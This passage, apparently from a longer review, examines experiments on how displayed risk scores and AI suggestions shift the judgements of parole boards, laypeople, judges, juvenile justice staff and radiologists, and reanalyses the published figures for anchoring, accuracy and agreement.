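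Attendance was voluntary, and by then 17 state systems, the District of Columbia and the National Parole Board of Canada had already volunteered as "observers" of the project. Agencies that send people to a research meeting are probably more interested in statistics than those that stay away, so the shift might have been smaller among typical board members. For the same reason, hostility to prediction is a less likely explanation for the continued disagreement.

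### What participants said about the scores

The organisers also wanted to know what participants thought of base expectancy scores. Participants' comments suggested that they would find even a reliable and valid score only marginally useful, which fits the low rank that boards gave statistical prediction in the project's survey. Their average decision still appeared to depend on the score.

One explanation is that the participants did not know what had influenced them. Each person saw only one version of a case, so he could not compare his decision with the one he would have made after seeing another score. Wilkins, Gottfredson and colleagues argue in *Information Selection and Use in Parole Decision-Making* (1973) that introspection is a poor guide anyway, because people know that they have reached a decision but usually cannot identify which fact settled it. Wilkins compares this to breathing,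 which nobody can describe from the inside even though everyone does it. The junior lawyers in the dice experiment showed a similar gap between what they said and how they sentenced.

The participants may also have been right to call the score "marginally useful" if it changed their decisions only slightly. If a 20-point difference in the score moves the average from 13 months to 11, a board member could accept that the score had influenced him and still think that the offence and the prisoner's conduct and release plans mattered much more. Deciding between these explanations would require each participant's own estimate of how far the score had moved him, as well as the actual shift in months.

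A third possibility is that the members took "useful" to mean helpful in choosing a prison term. A member choosing between 12 and 24 months gets little help from being told that 64% of similar men succeeded, because he still has to decide how that percentage should affect the term.

### Why a shared prediction need not bring agreement

Wilkins and colleagues observed that board members have different concerns when they read the same file. One looks mainly for signs that the prisoner will offend again. Another wants him to serve about as long as others in similar circumstances. Others consider deterrence, his behaviour in prison, or the decision's effect on the prison system.

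Suppose that two members accept that Robert Johnston has a 70% chance of success. The first is concerned with risk and might parole him immediately. The second is concerned with equal treatment and might hold him for another ten months because other car thieves with similar records served that long. If the score were changed to 50%, the first might add six months while the second still chose ten. The average would rise by three months, and the difference would fall from ten months to four. But if the first member had started out harsher than the second, the same change would have pushed them further apart. A shared score can therefore reduce disagreement on one case and increase it on another, with little overall effect.

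The companion experiments by Wilkins and colleagues give this account some support. Research clerks, criminology students, and hearing examiners and staff of the federal board chose which information to see before deciding a case. The researchers then repeated the procedure with small groups of parole decision-makers and others concerned with parole, using a slide projector to imitate a computer that retrieved items on request. Participants who favoured parole looked for different information from those who opposed it. The items they considered important changed from case to case, and extra information sometimes made them less confident.

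A displayed score is one more item in this process, and members may weigh it differently. A favourable score might settle the matter for a member already inclined to grant parole, while a colleague looking for evidence of improvement in prison might barely consider it. These differences in weight can increase disagreement, as in the earlier model.

Differing views of how serious the offences were may explain less of the disagreement than expected. In another part of the project, Gottfredson and colleagues found that board members and hearing examiners largely agreed when they rated the severity of offences. But people can agree that armed robbery is worse than car theft and still differ over whether a car thief should serve 12 months or 24.

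## Online experiments with laypeople judging defendants

The 1971 exercise had only 43 participants, too few to detect much besides large effects. Researchers can now recruit hundreds of people within days through crowdwork websites, where members of the public do short tasks for pay. Several teams have used these sites to study how people respond to a displayed risk score when they judge criminal defendants.

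Participants in these experiments read a vignette of a few sentences giving a real person's age, sex, charge and criminal record, and often race. The cases are several years old, so the researchers know what each person went on to do and can check every prediction. Participants only predict behaviour and do not choose a sentence or a release date. In the earlier model's terms, the experiments measure how a score changes the estimate of risk and leave severity out. On all the instruments, a higher score means a higher risk.

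### The same defendants with raised and lowered scores

One of the two experiments in Vaccaro and Waldo's *The effects of mixing machine learning and human judgement* (2019) is the closest modern counterpart to the parole board exercise. They randomly selected 40 defendants from records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and used risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool that many American state courts consult. One group of participants saw each defendant's COMPAS score lowered by three points, and another group saw it raised by three, with all scores kept between 0 and 10. Participants then gave each defendant their own risk score.

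The average rating was 3.88 in the group that saw lowered scores and 5.96 in the group that saw raised ones. This difference of 2.08 points would almost never arise by chance.

Vaccaro and Waldo report that the first group's ratings were 42.3% lower and that the anchoring index was 56.71%. Most readers would calculate neither figure from the two means:

| Gap of 2.08 points divided by | Result |
|---|---|
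| The midpoint of the two means (4.92) | 42.3% |
| The higher mean (5.96) | 34.9% |
| The lower mean (3.88) | 53.6% |
| A six-point difference in displayed scores | 34.7% |

The 42.3% is the gap as a share of the midpoint. In the ordinary sense of the words, 3.88 is 34.9% lower than 5.96.

The published index of 56.71% is harder to explain. The limits of the scale account for part of the discrepancy. A defendant with a real score of 9, for example, appeared as a 6 to one group and a 10 to the other, a difference of only four points. If the displayed scores differed by five points on average, the index would be about 42%. For the limits of the scale to raise it to 56.71%, the average difference would have to be about 3.7 points, and almost every defendant would need a real score at one end of the scale. The published figure is an average over the 40 defendants, and an average of ratios can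 exceed the ratio of the averages, but only a very uneven pattern of responses would explain the remaining difference.

The 56.71% figure may instead measure how much higher the second group's ratings were, as a percentage. The overall means give an increase of 53.6%, and averaging the increases case by case could give 56.71%. Vaccaro and Waldo also report an index of 67% for the dice experiment with junior lawyers, although the average sentences imply about 50%. An index of roughly 35% to 42% is a safer reading of their own experiment.

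Their conclusion that the scores biased people's judgement goes further than the evidence. Participants believed they were seeing a genuine COMPAS score, and in the companion experiment COMPAS was right about more defendants than unaided participants were. A person in that position should give the score considerable weight, perhaps more than 42%. The experiment shows that a false score misleads people who cannot know it is false.

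### Why real scores did not improve accuracy

In the companion experiment, 225 people in three groups of 75 judged the same 40 defendants. One group saw no score, another saw the real COMPAS score, and the third saw the score with a warning that such scores may overstate the risk for minority offenders. The warning's wording followed a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and earned a bonus if they were right more than 65% of the time.

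Participants were right 54.2% of the time with no score, 51.0% with the score, and 53.5% with the score and the warning. Neither the score nor the warning made a statistically significant difference. COMPAS alone was right 65.0% of the time.

False scores could shift ratings by two points even though real scores did not improve accuracy, because a real score often lies close to what a person already thinks, and a shift in rating does not always change a yes-or-no prediction. Suppose a participant would rate a defendant 5 on her own and gives the displayed score half the weight. A real score of 5 leaves her rating at 5, while false scores of 2 and 8 move it to 3.5 and 6.5. If she predicts a new crime only for defendants she rates 7 or higher, her prediction is the same in all three cases.

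Accuracy also improves only modestly when participants do change some answers. When a participant and COMPAS disagree, exactly one of them is right. COMPAS was right 10.8 percentage points more often overall, so a participant who accepted its prediction in a random tenth of these disagreements would gain about 1.1 points. Accepting it in half of them would add 5.4 points.

An experiment of this size would not detect a gain of one point. The 95% confidence interval for the score's effect, calculated from the reported p-value, runs from a fall of about 7.5 points to a rise of about 1. Participants therefore cannot have relied on COMPAS both heavily and sensibly for their yes-or-no answers, but they may have used it occasionally. Some said they ignored the score, some said they relied on it, and others said they used it as a starting point or to check a view they had already formed.

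Displaying a risk score can also change who benefits without changing the average. In her undergraduate thesis on the two experiments, *Algorithms in Human Decision-Making* (2019), Vaccaro reports that participants who saw COMPAS scores made predictions more favourable to white defendants relative to black ones. She also found that participants only sometimes noticed the scores' influence on them.

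### How far people move towards a real score

Asking people for a probability can reveal changes in their judgment that a yes-or-no answer would miss. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people to estimate, in steps of 10 percentage points, the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. Each participant judged 25 defendants from a pool of 500. A group of 304 participants saw the estimate of a statistical model that the researchers had built to resemble the risk assessment tools used in American courts, and the other 250 saw no estimate.

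Green and Chen measured the model's influence on participants' average estimate for each defendant. They used a group version of weight of advice, which replaces a participant's first estimate with the average estimate of people who didn't see the model's. They excluded 112 defendants for whom the model's estimate and the unaided group's average differed by less than five points. The average influence was 0.61, so participants gave the model's estimate more weight than their own judgement.

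Here the real score did improve predictions. Participants earned a reward for each estimate, equal to one minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which was 1 for a violation and 0 for no violation. For a defendant who commits no violation, an estimate of 30% earns 0.91 and an estimate of 70% earns 0.51. The average reward was 0.756 without the model's estimate and 0.786 with it. The model's estimates alone would have earned 0.807, so participants achieved about 59% of the improvement they would have made by copying them.

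Of the participants who saw the model's estimates, 64.1% earned less than they would have by copying every estimate, and 23.7% earned more. Among those who described their method, the ten people who said they had followed the model completely did best. On average, these participants relied too little on this model, which is the opposite of what a bias towards the score would produce.

Participants also raised their estimates more readily for black defendants than for white ones. When the model's estimate was higher than the unaided average, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. A later experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*, did not reproduce this difference.

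### Recording an estimate before seeing the score

Fogliato and colleagues mainly studied whether people rely more on a score when they see it before forming a view. Their 531 participants judged people whom Pennsylvania courts had sentenced. For each person, they estimated the chance of a new arrest within three years, from 0% to 100%, and also gave a yes-or-no prediction. After 14 practice cases with no score, about half the participants saw a statistical model's estimate alongside each of the next 25 cases. The others answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise their answers.

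The researchers expected people who saw the model's estimate at once to stay closer to it. The opposite happened:

| Participants' estimate | Average distance from the model's estimate |
|---|---|
| First estimate, before seeing the model's | 18.8 points |
| Estimate made with the model's in view from the start | 16.1 points |
| Revised estimate, after seeing the model's | 13.3 points |

Seeing the model's estimate from the start brought people's estimates about 14% closer to it than unaided estimates were, and revising brought them about 29% closer. Among those who revised, the average weight of advice was 0.37, excluding cases where the first estimate was already within five points of the model's.

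A likely reason is that asking participants to answer again right after their first answer, with only the model's estimate added, encourages them to revise. Someone who sees everything at once can pass over the number. Participants who recorded an estimate first also reported changing their risk estimates because of the model in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for those who saw everything at once. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that writing down a first estimate made participants more aware of the model's influence.

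The significance tests in this comparison treat each prediction as independent, although every participant made 25, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the tests imply. Participants also worked fast, taking a median of ten seconds per assessment. About 900 of the 1,438 people who began the survey failed a check on whether they were reading the vignettes.

Whichever order people saw things in, their yes-or-no answers in this experiment were right about 57% of the time. In another study, recording an estimate first did help slightly, as Green and Chen found in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). They gave 1,156 people defendants to judge and 732 people loan applications, with 40 cases each, and varied how participants saw the model's estimate. The rewards worked as in their earlier experiment:

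| Condition | Average reward, defendants | Average reward, loans |
|---|---|---|
| No model estimate | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Model estimate shown with the case | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own estimate first, then the model's | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Some participants found the model's answer already filled in, and others saw which facts had raised or lowered the estimate. Neither group did significantly better or worse than people who saw only the estimate.

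People who estimated a defendant's risk before seeing the model's estimate, and then revised, earned an average of 0.772 for their first estimates. This was almost as much as participants who could see the model's estimate when they answered. They had learned from earlier cases which kinds of defendant the model rated as risky. Their first estimates already accounted for about two thirds of their total improvement over people who never saw the model.

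This complicates the measurement of weight of advice. After a few cases, a participant's "own" estimate partly reflects what she has learned from earlier scores. The ratio measures only how far she moves from that estimate towards the current score, so it misses the earlier learning. Researchers who want an unaided estimate need to collect it before participants see any scores, or from a separate group that sees none.

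### Yes-or-no answers move less

Fogliato and colleagues' participants moved their probability estimates more than a third of the way towards the model's, but the model had little effect on their yes-or-no answers. They changed those answers in only 10.2% of the cases where they had a chance to revise. Their agreement with the model, counting any estimate above 50% as a prediction of arrest, rose from 61.7% to 65.4%.

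Participants' yes-or-no predictions in this experiment did not always match their own risk estimates. To earn the most money, they should have predicted an arrest whenever they thought one was more likely than not, but only about a third always did so. When participants estimated the risk at between 40% and 49%, they still predicted an arrest 44% of the time. Overall, they predicted that 59% of the offenders would be arrested again, although their average risk estimate was 50% and the true rate was 42%.

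These participants saw the model's estimate as a percentage and had to decide whether it meant yes or no. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) removed that step by showing a yes-or-no prediction. In the main experiment, 103 people, most of whom had served on a jury, judged 50 Broward County defendants. They said whether each defendant would commit a crime within two years, read a computer program's prediction, and answered again. The researchers told them each time that the program was correct for 68% of defendants.

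Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 answers, or 7.6%. They switched to the program's prediction in 340 of those cases and away from it in 50. Participants had no reason to change many of their answers, since 71.7% already matched the prediction. Of the 1,458 answers that initially differed from it, they changed 340, or 23%, to match.

Participants' accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, about what they would have gained by switching answers at random. The program was right 7.8 points more often than they were, so accepting its advice in a random 23% of disagreements would have added about 1.8 points. Fifty random switches away from its advice would have subtracted about 0.4, leaving an expected gain of 1.4 points. Participants were apparently no better than chance at telling when the program was right and they were wrong.

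Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that advice predicting no new crime had a stronger effect than advice predicting one, but their results suggest the reverse, if anything, once the number of initial disagreements is taken into account. Participants switched to "no" 260 times and to "yes" 130 times, but they had many more chances to switch to "no". Their initial answers contradicted a prediction of no crime 1,149 times and a prediction of crime 309 times. After the advice, disagreements of the first kind fell by 18% and disagreements of the second kind by 26%.

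### Feedback and payment

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told some new participants after every case whether the defendant had reoffended, which could have helped them learn when to rely on the score. These participants changed their answers no more often than before, even when the researchers arranged the cases so that the program was mostly right or mostly wrong at the start. The groups had only 20 people each, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

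Feedback made participants' predictions worse in Green and Chen's experiment. Participants who learned each defendant's outcome earned an average of 0.751, no better than people without the model. After the first case, they made more estimates of 0% and 100%, and the rate at which they matched the model's estimate fell from 42.9% to about 26%. This may be because outcomes are all-or-nothing. When a defendant with a 30% risk stayed out of trouble, 0% may have looked like the right estimate, even though one outcome can't show that.

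Grgić-Hlača and colleagues paid one group 20 pence for each correct prediction and deducted 20 pence for each wrong one. This group changed their answers after the advice about as often as unpaid participants did. However, the margin of error was nearly four percentage points in either direction, which is large compared with the normal rate of 7.6%.

Unequal penalties affected people's predictions before they saw any advice. When wrongly predicting a crime cost 50 pence and wrongly predicting none cost 10, participants were 6.8 percentage points less likely to predict a crime. With the penalties reversed, they were 10.9 points more likely to predict one. Dawson's parole boards likewise took the consequences of a mistake into account.

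Participants followed the advice more only when the researchers paid them to agree with it. Two groups earned 10 pence whenever they matched the program, whether or not it was right. If they departed from it, the payments differed:

| Group | Correct departure | Wrong departure | Confidence needed to depart | Answers changed after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment for agreement | none | none | not applicable | 7.6% |
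| Weak incentive | gain 50p | lose 20p | 43% | about 14% |
| Strong incentive | gain 20p | lose 50p | 86% | about 16% |

The confidence column shows how sure a participant had to be that the program was wrong for disagreeing with it to pay better than agreeing. Under the weak incentive, disagreeing paid better for anyone who thought the program more likely wrong than right, while under the strong incentive it paid better only for someone nearly certain the program was wrong. Yet the two groups changed their answers at similar rates. They seem to have responded more to being paid for agreement than to the odds at which disagreeing paid better.

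Paying participants to agree with the program is a risky way to improve their accuracy. It raised accuracy to 64.5% under the strong incentive because the program was more accurate than the participants. If the program had been less accurate than they were, the same payment would have encouraged them to copy its mistakes.

### What the experiments mean by anchoring

Vaccaro and Waldo use "anchoring" to mean that ratings move towards a displayed score. Fogliato and colleagues use it to mean the extra reliance they expected from people who saw the score before forming an estimate. They report no anchoring because showing the score first did not make people rely on it more. Their participants still moved an average of 37% of the way towards the score, within the 35% to 42% range that fits Vaccaro and Waldo's means, so the two experiments agree more than their conclusions suggest.

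Neither team tests for anchoring in the stricter sense, where people move toward the score more than it warrants. That would require showing that people would have predicted better if they had moved less. Green and Chen's results suggest the opposite, at least on average.

Much of the remaining disagreement between the experiments comes from their design:

| Experiment | Score shown | When participants saw it | Answer | Result |
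|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and Waldo, altered scores | COMPAS score, up or down three points | With the vignette | Risk rating | Means 2.08 points apart |
| Vaccaro and Waldo, real scores | COMPAS score | With the vignette | Yes or no | No clear change in accuracy |
| Green and Chen, *Disparate Interactions* | Real probability | With the vignette | Probability | Influence of 0.61 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Real probability | With the vignette, or after a first answer | Probability, and yes or no | Weight of 0.37 in revised estimates; 10.2% of yes-or-no answers changed |
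| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues | Real yes-or-no prediction | After a first answer | Yes or no | 7.6% of answers changed |

False scores produce a large average shift because they lie far from people's own views. Yes-or-no answers seldom change because most shifts in a person's estimate do not cross their threshold for answering yes. People can copy a score most easily when the score and the answer use the same coarse scale. Green and Chen rounded the model's estimates to the nearest 10% and asked for answers in the same steps, and participants gave exactly the model's number 40.8% of the time. This may be one reason they found more influence than Fogliato and colleagues, whose participants moved a slider in steps of 1%.

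### Whether people agreed more

The 1971 study also found that members who saw the same score still disagreed, but this finding has received much less attention. None of these teams reports the standard deviation of different people's answers about the same defendant, with and without a score.

Green and Chen compared the full set of estimates for each defendant with and without the model. The two sets differed more when the model's estimate was further from the unaided average, so the model affected more than the mean. But the sets could differ because one was higher, narrower, or both, so this comparison doesn't show whether the model changed how much people disagreed. Vaccaro and Waldo give confidence intervals for their two mean ratings, but these measure how precisely the means are known, not how much people disagreed about one defendant.

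An average influence of 0.61 can leave people disagreeing a little or a lot, depending on how influence varies between them. Suppose unaided estimates for a defendant average 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the model's estimate is 60%. If everyone gives the model a weight of 0.61, the mean rises to about 52% and the standard deviation falls to 7.8 points. If instead 61% of people copy the model and the rest ignore it, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 15.8 points. The many exact matches in Green and Chen's data suggest that real behaviour lay between these extremes.

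In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, participants' yes-or-no predictions agreed with the program's 71.7% of the time before they saw its advice and 77.3% afterwards. If the agreement rate had been the same for every defendant, two participants chosen at random would have contradicted each other about 41% of the time before the advice and 35% afterwards. Agreement varied from case to case, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that shared advice made predictions somewhat more alike.

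Researchers could settle the matter by reanalysing the individual answers. The best data would come from experiments in which everyone judged the same defendants, such as Vaccaro and Waldo's, with 40 defendants, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues', with 50. Fogliato and colleagues spread their participants over 3,521 offenders, so each offender received only eight assessments on average, some made with the model's estimate and some without. This design works for studying average reliance on the model, but it gives a very noisy measure of how much participants disagreed about any one offender.

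### From predictions to sentences

Even if these experiments clearly showed closer agreement, they would show it only for predictions. Fogliato and colleagues say they would not be surprised if judges predicting risk in the same exercise behaved much like their participants. They see a larger obstacle to applying the results to real sentencing, which is that a judge's sentence depends on more than risk.

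Their Pennsylvania records include the sentences, so they could compare what judges did with what participants predicted. The state's sentencing guidelines grade each offence by its gravity. For offenders with similar prior records, each one-step increase in gravity was associated with 63% higher odds that a judge imposed incarceration, but only 5% higher odds that participants predicted a new arrest.

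The difference is clearest in drug cases. Judges incarcerated 68% of people with felony drug offences and 21% of those with misdemeanour drug offences. The two groups were rearrested at almost the same rate, 47% and 45%, so a perfectly accurate risk score would have had nearly the same average in both.

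## Experiments with judges and doctors

Experienced judges and radiologists should make smaller errors in their own field than the laypeople in the online experiments made when judging defendants. They should therefore move less towards a displayed score under the earlier weighting formula, and may also notice more easily when a score doesn't fit the case. But an expert who overrates her own judgement will ignore good advice. Experience doesn't guarantee resistance to bad numbers either, since practising judges in the sentencing research responded even to demands they had been told were random.

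In some experiments with professionals, researchers show a doctor a wrong answer, such as a cancer category for a healthy breast, and count how often the doctor accepts it. In others, they show different risk levels or probabilities for the same case and measure how much the judgement changes. A doctor can change her estimate without changing her diagnosis, just as laypeople's estimates changed more than their yes-or-no answers.

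### Judges sentencing a poor and an affluent defendant

In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), Skeem, Scurich and Monahan asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to choose probation, jail or prison for a man convicted of a drug offence. They randomly assigned each judge one of four versions of the case. The defendant was either relatively poor (a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school) or relatively affluent (a computer technician with a degree). Half the versions included information from a risk assessment instrument that put him at medium risk. The rest of the file was the same.

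Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary with long extracts from the article, gives the chance that a judge chose jail or prison:

| Defendant | No risk information | Risk information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 points |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 points |

The chance of incarceration, averaged over the two men, was about 53% with or without the information, so a study that measured only average severity would have found no effect.

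If the judges were split evenly, about 85 read each version, and a change of 15 points is only about twice its standard error. The difference between the two changes, 30.5 points, is nearly three times its standard error, so the evidence that the information affected decisions about the two men differently is stronger than the evidence that it affected decisions about either man alone.

Skeem and colleagues suggest that, when sentencing, judges may see poverty as a partial excuse if they are thinking about blame, but as a reason to expect more crime if they are thinking about the future. Risk information may shift their attention from blame to the future. The researchers also suggest that judges may have read the same score as a sign of greater danger when the defendant was poor. If the first explanation is right, displaying a score can also change how much risk matters to the decision, which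 was treated as fixed in the earlier model of time held.

The risk information barely changed how often judges would disagree. Without it, 45.8% of judges chose incarceration for the poor man, so two judges picked at random would disagree about incarcerating him 50% of the time, about the same rate as if each had tossed a coin. With the information, they would disagree 47% of the time. For the affluent man, the rate rises from 48% to 49%.

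Skeem and colleagues chose a case in which probation and incarceration were both plausible sentences. They expect weaker effects in real courtrooms, where judges have fuller files and meet the people involved. They either included the risk information or left it out, so their results cannot show how much a sentence changes when a score rises by a given amount.

### One youth with four risk labels

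Many instruments give a court a risk category instead of a percentage. McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, varied that category for a single case. Their 309 participants worked in American juvenile justice; 79% were probation officers and 15% were judges or magistrates. They read about Michael, a 15-year-old arrested for the first time, for simple assault. Versions of the case differed in his race and in whether a risk assessment had rated him at low, moderate, high or very high risk. Participants then estimated the chance that he would commit another crime within a year.

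| Michael's risk label | Mean estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.1% | 11.7 points |
| Moderate | 37.3% | 17.6 points |
| High | 51.3% | 20.0 points |
| Very high | 54.9% | 19.8 points |

(Elsewhere the article gives 52.9% for the last mean.) Replacing "low" with "high" raised the average estimate by 34 points, although nothing else about Michael had changed, while replacing "high" with "very high" added less than four points. When the same staff estimated the risk of an unnamed youth from the label alone, they put "high" at 60.5% and "very high" at 73.1%, a much wider gap. They may have found the top label hard to believe for Michael because it was his first arrest and the assault was minor. They also saw only one label for Michael but judged all four for the unnamed youth, which encourages people to space their answers out.

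A risk category doesn't state a probability, so readers have to estimate one themselves. Participants who read that Michael was at low risk put his chance of another crime anywhere from 0% to 50%. They had little information to base an estimate on. Only 12.5% said that risk reports in their area stated a percentage, and more than half of those worked in states whose tools don't provide one. An anchoring index also can't be calculated for labels without numbers, because there is no numerical difference between the labels to divide the 34 points by.

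Estimates that average 17% have little room below them, so they cannot spread as widely as estimates around 50%. The increase in standard deviation with higher labels therefore does not show that higher labels cause disagreement. The experiment also had no group without a label, so it cannot show whether any label brought people closer together than the facts alone would have.

McPhee and colleagues excluded 221 people who failed at least one question about what they had read. Participants who saw the "very high" label failed or skipped the question about risk more often than the others. If some of them did so because they rejected the label rather than overlooked it, excluding them made the label look more persuasive than it was.

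In the second part, Michael returned to court six months later after a positive marijuana test. Participants said how likely they would be to revoke his probation and place him in a residential facility, or to recommend this to the judge. The label had no clear effect on their answers. The average likelihood was 10.5%, and most participants preferred treatment, a warning or more testing, so even a much better label could hardly have lowered the average.

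The article is inconsistent about the size of this effect. It gives −1.5 points per step up in risk as both the label's total effect on placement and the part of that effect that did not pass through the estimate of reoffending. These figures cannot both be right, because the part that did pass through the estimate was +3.5 points. The total effect is therefore either a fall of 1.5 points per step or a rise of about 2, and neither is large.

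Staff who thought Michael was more likely to reoffend were also more likely to place him. When their estimate was 20 points higher, the chance of placement was about 4 points higher. McPhee and colleagues conclude that staff act on their own interpretation of a risk category rather than on the category itself. But they randomised the labels, not the estimates. If stricter staff also tend to be more pessimistic about reoffending, higher estimates would go with more placements even if the estimates had no effect on the decision.

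### A rating that repeats the file

A risk score adds less when the facts of the case already point the same way. *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments* (Jonnson and Viljoen, 2020) asked 139 judges, nearly all American, about an adolescent who had pleaded guilty to theft. In one version he had a history of violence, trouble at school, unstable housing and suspected links to a gang. In the other he had a job, a close family and a commitment to school. Some judges also read that an "empirically supported risk assessment tool" had rated him high risk in the first version or low risk in the second, so the rating always agreed with the facts.

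| Recommendation | No rating | Rating shown |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive placement, high-risk youth | 48.8% | 56.0% |
| Restrictive placement, low-risk youth | 2.9% | 0% |
| Intensive programme, high-risk youth | 78.6% | 96.0% |
| Intensive programme, low-risk youth | 16.1% | 12.1% |

All four differences are in the expected direction, but the groups had only 28 to 45 judges each. Even for programmes, the test of whether the rating widened the gap between the two youths fell just short of statistical significance. The rating did not make judges see the high-risk youth as harder to rehabilitate or more deserving of punishment.

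Jonnson and Viljoen also measured how much the judges disagreed, which few experiments with displayed scores have done. For the high-risk youth's programme, the standard deviation was 0.76 without the rating and 0.50 with it, a fall of about a third that is unlikely to be due to chance. The rating did not significantly change how much the judges disagreed about his placement, which determines whether he lives at home.

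The closer agreement on programmes is partly a result of the shift in the average, since few judges can disagree once 96% recommend an intensive programme. The result is also consistent with the idea that a score helps most where risk is the main consideration. Judges might readily accept that a youth at high risk needs more support but still differ over whether a theft justifies taking him from his home. There is no correct sentence to compare the recommendations with, so the experiment cannot show whether closer agreement made them better.

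Judges may also use only a few of the facts they read. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Dhami and Ayton in which a rule with just two factors best described the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants. A judge who decides that way will respond to a score only if it becomes one of the two factors. In Jonnson and Viljoen's survey, about half the judges said a tool's result should count for less than clinical opinion, and 8% said it should count for more. The survey's response rate was 9.2%, so these judges may not be typical.

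### Wrong answers on mammograms

Medical studies can test accuracy better, because a scan usually has a right answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard code for what a breast image shows, which guides further care. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram and believed it came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

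| Readers | Number | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced readers had been interpreting mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years, according to RSNA's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When the suggested category was wrong, the very experienced readers chose the correct one more than twice as often as the inexperienced readers, but still only 45.5% of the time. That figure is rough because the group had only five people.

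The fall from 80% to 20% combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, so it does not show that the suggestions caused errors in 60% of cases. If inexperienced readers would have been right half the time on their own, for example, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by 30. The right and wrong suggestions also came with different mammograms, and if the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder to read, some of the gap would reflect that difficulty.

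These readers sometimes rejected the system's suggestions. If the percentages hold for the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions, the inexperienced readers were correct on about 62% of the 40 mammograms, below the 70% they would have scored by accepting every suggestion. They adopted most of the system's errors and rejected about a fifth of its correct answers. The very experienced readers were correct on about 71%, close to the score from accepting every suggestion.

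The review *Augmentation or erosion* warns against applying these percentages to everyday practice, because the system was simulated and was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. A more accurate tool would expose readers to fewer errors, but they would also have more reason to trust it and might accept a larger share of its errors.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each assessed brain scans from 20 cases twice, once with AI findings and once without. In some cases, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) where there was only a normal variation. Inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings of these cases when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the AI's false finding. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers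 it was 19 both times.

The two experiments differ on whether long experience fully protects against the influence of a suggestion. Thirty readings from a few people cannot rule out a modest effect on experts, and the tasks were different. Choosing among several BI-RADS categories often involves borderline judgements, which a suggestion can change, while a specialist who recognises a harmless branching vessel has less reason to reconsider.

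### One case with two risk percentages

The closest medical counterpart to the parole board exercise is *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers wrote 15 breast imaging reports with the help of ChatGPT and made two versions of each. One version showed an AI estimate of cancer risk that fit the radiologists' view of the case, and the other showed an estimate that did not. The two estimates differed by 33 to 80 percentage points, with a median of 41. Twenty trainee radiologists each read all 15 reports in one of two randomly assigned sets of versions.

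The trainees chose between annual screening, a short-term follow-up, further imaging and a biopsy. The table gives the share of correct choices:

| Trainees | Estimate fitted the case | Estimate was misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Early stage (10 people) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced (10 people) | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The consequences would have been most serious in the cancer cases. Early-stage trainees chose correctly in 92% of these cases when the estimate was correctly high, and in 48% when it was misleading. Advanced trainees did slightly better with the misleading estimate (96% versus 88%), but each of these percentages comes from only about 25 decisions.

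Trainees rated their trust in each estimate on a scale from 1 to 5. Advanced trainees gave a median rating of 5 to estimates that fit the case and 1 to misleading ones, while early-stage trainees gave medians of 4 and 3. The advanced group could tell the two kinds apart and gave the misleading estimates almost no weight.

These errors were easy to spot, however. A doctor who would suspect an estimate 41 points out of line with a report may not suspect one that is 10 points out. The trainees also read written descriptions, so they did not have to find lesions on images. The advanced trainees had finished a rotation in breast radiology and made better decisions even when the estimate fit the report, so the groups differed in more than their resistance to wrong estimates.

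The experiment displayed risk as a percentage, but it mainly measures whether trainees accepted errors. Each percentage came with a sentence interpreting the risk, so the trainees saw a wrong conclusion as well as a wrong number. They also answered with categories and actions. To measure how much each percentage point changes a trainee's estimate of the risk, the researchers would have needed to vary only the percentage and ask for that estimate.

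The category a doctor assigns doesn't always determine the action they choose, just as a risk estimate doesn't always determine a parole date. When the AI's figure was right, early-stage trainees gave the correct BI-RADS group in only 44% of cancer cases but chose the right next step in 92%. They could evidently see that something needed a biopsy without classifying it correctly.

### Good advice that doctors underuse

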